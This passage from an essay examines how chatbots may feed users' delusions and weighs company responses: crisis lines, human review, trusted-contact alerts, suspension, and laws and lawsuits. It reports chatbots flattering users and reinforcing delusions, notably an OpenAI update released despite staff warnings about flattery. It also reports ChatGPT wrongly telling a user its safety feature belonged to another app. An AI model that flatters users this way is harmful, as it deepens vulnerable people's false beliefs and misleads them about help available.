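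In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Complaints about losing a choice were more likely to include demands for rights, roughly as reactance theory predicts. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

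Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users also objected to how GPT-4o had changed while it was still available and to how OpenAI had managed its retirement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. In November, an OpenAI employee posted that he hoped the model would die soon. Both were probably jokes, but some users believed GPT-4o was alive.

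*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found a large difference between Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o was withdrawn, with some groups turning to grief much sooner and others to protest or humor. It recommends gradual changes, clear notice and a period in which both models are available. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) compares the grief to bereavement, but says mourners get little sympathy because other people don't recognize the loss as real. It describes such separations as unannounced, which is true only of the first GPT-4o withdrawal, not the second.

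Advance notice and a period of overlap between old and new models make sense for users who are attached to a model but not deluded. An overlap also gives a deluded user more time with the model that agrees with him. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August, paying users got six more months with it. A company could keep the old model available but block it in conversations that appear delusional. OpenAI did something like this when it switched models mid-chat.

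These studies show that a sudden withdrawal upset many people, but not how it affected anyone's delusions. Someone who lost interest in his theory once GPT-5 stopped praising it had no reason to post under #keep4o, and someone in hospital may not have been able to. Users also lost only one model, and could talk to its replacement the same day. They complained that the replacement was colder, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, tested that complaint and found that empathy had not changed.

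OpenAI's own records could provide far better evidence than hashtags. The company could compare people who were still using GPT-4o every day in early February with equally heavy users of other models, and check whether signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking rose or fell in each group after February 13. This comparison would miss anyone who left ChatGPT, and OpenAI would need to protect users' privacy.

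### Crisis lines and human reviewers

Companies already refer people to crisis lines. Seeing a phone number does almost no harm to a wrongly flagged user, so companies can accept a high error rate for this step. The repeated crises in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* suggest that a phone number is often not enough, but they don't prove it. All 19 participants had reported harm, and someone who called the number and recovered might never have joined the study.

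A crisis line is also a poor fit for a man who feels wonderful and believes he has solved gravity. He might accept a physicist's opinion, a doctor's appointment about his sleep or, once he has doubts, an introduction to a peer group.

The Stanford researchers suggest that companies explore having crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation. A responder could ask how long the person has been awake and notice whether the answer makes sense. The user wouldn't have to make a call. But learning that a stranger has been reading their chats could terrify someone with persecutory beliefs, so the responder would have to say who they are and let the user decline, as exit counselors do. Nobody has tested this yet, and a trial could begin with people who agree in advance.

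OpenAI has trained staff who read flagged conversations but don't take part in them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how they look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, then dismiss the flag, enforce the rules or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Human review could correct a detector that is wrong 94% of the time, but at five minutes per user, checking one week's 8.5 million flags would take nearly 18,000 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it already has.

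So the company has to narrow down the flagged cases before staff review them, perhaps to users who also seem not to be sleeping or who plan to act on the belief soon. Some people with less acute delusions would then get no human review. That seems acceptable if the chatbot still gives them better replies, because a delay of a few days matters less for them.

### Alerting a relative or friend

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced a way for adults to choose someone the company may alert. The contact has a week to accept the role. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they also see a serious risk, the contact gets a brief message that gives the general reason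 and suggests checking in, but includes no part of the chat.

The feature's main weakness so far is that people have to know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a colleague of the reporter opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked ChatGPT, it at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people thinking seriously about suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may be reluctant to name anyone.

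Alerts can also fail after a family has set them up, as *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported in October. The same month, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covered tests by Common Sense Media in which promised protections for teenagers didn't work. An unreliable alert could be worse than none, because a parent who relies on it may watch less closely.

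Extending Trusted Contact to delusions would be harder than it looks. A message asking the contact to check in may be enough when the danger is suicide, but a sister who gets one about her deluded brother might call him, hear that he is thrilled with his work and stop worrying. The contact can also be the wrong person. Brooks might well have named Louis, who thought the discovery could be real. Another user might have named his wife and later come to believe that she was part of a plot against him.

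Still, this is probably the most promising of the stronger measures, because the person consents to it while well. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her suicide support groups had asked for something similar so that they could choose a contact while thinking clearly. Someone who has already had an episode could also write the instructions: "If I talk to you all night for three nights and mention my brother's messages again, tell my sister, and tell her why."

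Enrolling such people would also make the detector's flags far more likely to be right. Suppose 10,000 people who have had an episode sign up, and 200 of them are relapsing in a given week. The same detector would flag 190 of those 200 and 98 of the other 9,800, so two-thirds of its flags would be right instead of 6%. The relapse rate is invented for illustration. A company can act on much weaker signals when it is watching people who have a known risk and have asked to be watched.

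Without that consent, the company would be telling a relative about someone's private conversations based on a guess. People confide in chatbots about affairs, abuse and illegal drug use. If users learn that ChatGPT may report them, those most afraid of their families or of psychiatrists may stop mentioning their symptoms or move to a service with fewer safeguards. Letting a reviewer read the conversations is also an intrusion, though a smaller one. The Pulitzer Center article describes a woman named Sarah who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

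OpenAI will report a user to the police without their consent only when it sees an imminent and credible threat to other people. English doctors could detain Shah and Morrin's patient on similar grounds.

### Suspending access

Suspending an account is the most drastic step, and OpenAI uses it mainly as a punishment. If reviewers decide that a user has tried to plan violence with ChatGPT, the company aims to immediately close all of the user's accounts and block new ones, though the user can appeal.

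This rule could easily apply to a deluded user, such as the man in the Stanford logs who threatened to avenge his AI girlfriend. Closing his account would end the chatbot's encouragement, but it would also take away whatever he had left of her, confirm his view of AI companies and perhaps send him to a competitor with a worse chatbot. The company could no longer see what he was planning. If the threat is credible, then before closing the account, the company has to tell someone who can reach him in person.

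There is no good evidence on whether suspension helps people who are deluded but not violent. Taka got worse after he quit, and Jim and Brisson's uncle recovered while still using their chatbots. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it took a related precaution by instructing them not to do so if a user might be about to harm himself or someone else.

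Companies can't reasonably suspend accounts automatically, because that would lock out nearly 8 million healthy people in a week. A voluntary lockout makes more sense. A recovering user could ask the company to lock him out at night or for a month, with a delay before he can reverse it. Deleting his account isn't enough, because he can easily open another.

### Growth and flattery

A company that earns more when users come back has a reason not to send them away. In April 2025, OpenAI tested several versions of an update, and users returned most often to the one known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH flattered people and was too quick to prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days after complaints. The March version it restored was itself among the updates Altman later called too sycophantic. Brooks asked ChatGPT about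 pi in May.

By October, the safer GPT-5 was unpopular with users who found it cold. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to a product because it is useful.

Keeping deluded users would do little for OpenAI's growth. If every one of the 0.07% left, growth of 5% would become growth of 4.93%. Brooks, who averaged 14 hours a day, also added no more to the daily user count than someone who wants a recipe. The conflict between growth and safety lies in the chatbot's tone, because the warmth and praise that bring back millions of ordinary users also reinforce delusions. OpenAI can therefore offer generous help to people in crisis without changing that tone. A better test of its priorities would be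 whether it ever releases a less flattering model despite expecting to lose users, and keeps it when users complain.

### Laws and lawsuits

Two American states, New York and California, regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California also requires companies to remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

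Neither law requires a procedure for delusions. The New York reminder wouldn't contradict someone who believes he has awakened a conscious machine, because he already knows it isn't human.

The courts may do more. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and by November the company faced five wrongful death suits. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a court had brought several mental health cases together in a single California proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important facts. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) describes the case of Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly coming to rely on ChatGPT emotionally.

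Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI. Florida sued that month, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

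Plaintiffs will find it as hard as researchers do to prove causation from chat logs. The states' claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety may be easier to prove, because it depends more on what the company knew and told people.

The lawsuits could either encourage or discourage detection. A flag that nobody acted on is damaging evidence in court, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that a company not look. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring companies to look and report what they find. The Stanford researchers recommend that companies share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These cases would help researchers learn which early signs precede a crisis and which belong to the other 94%.
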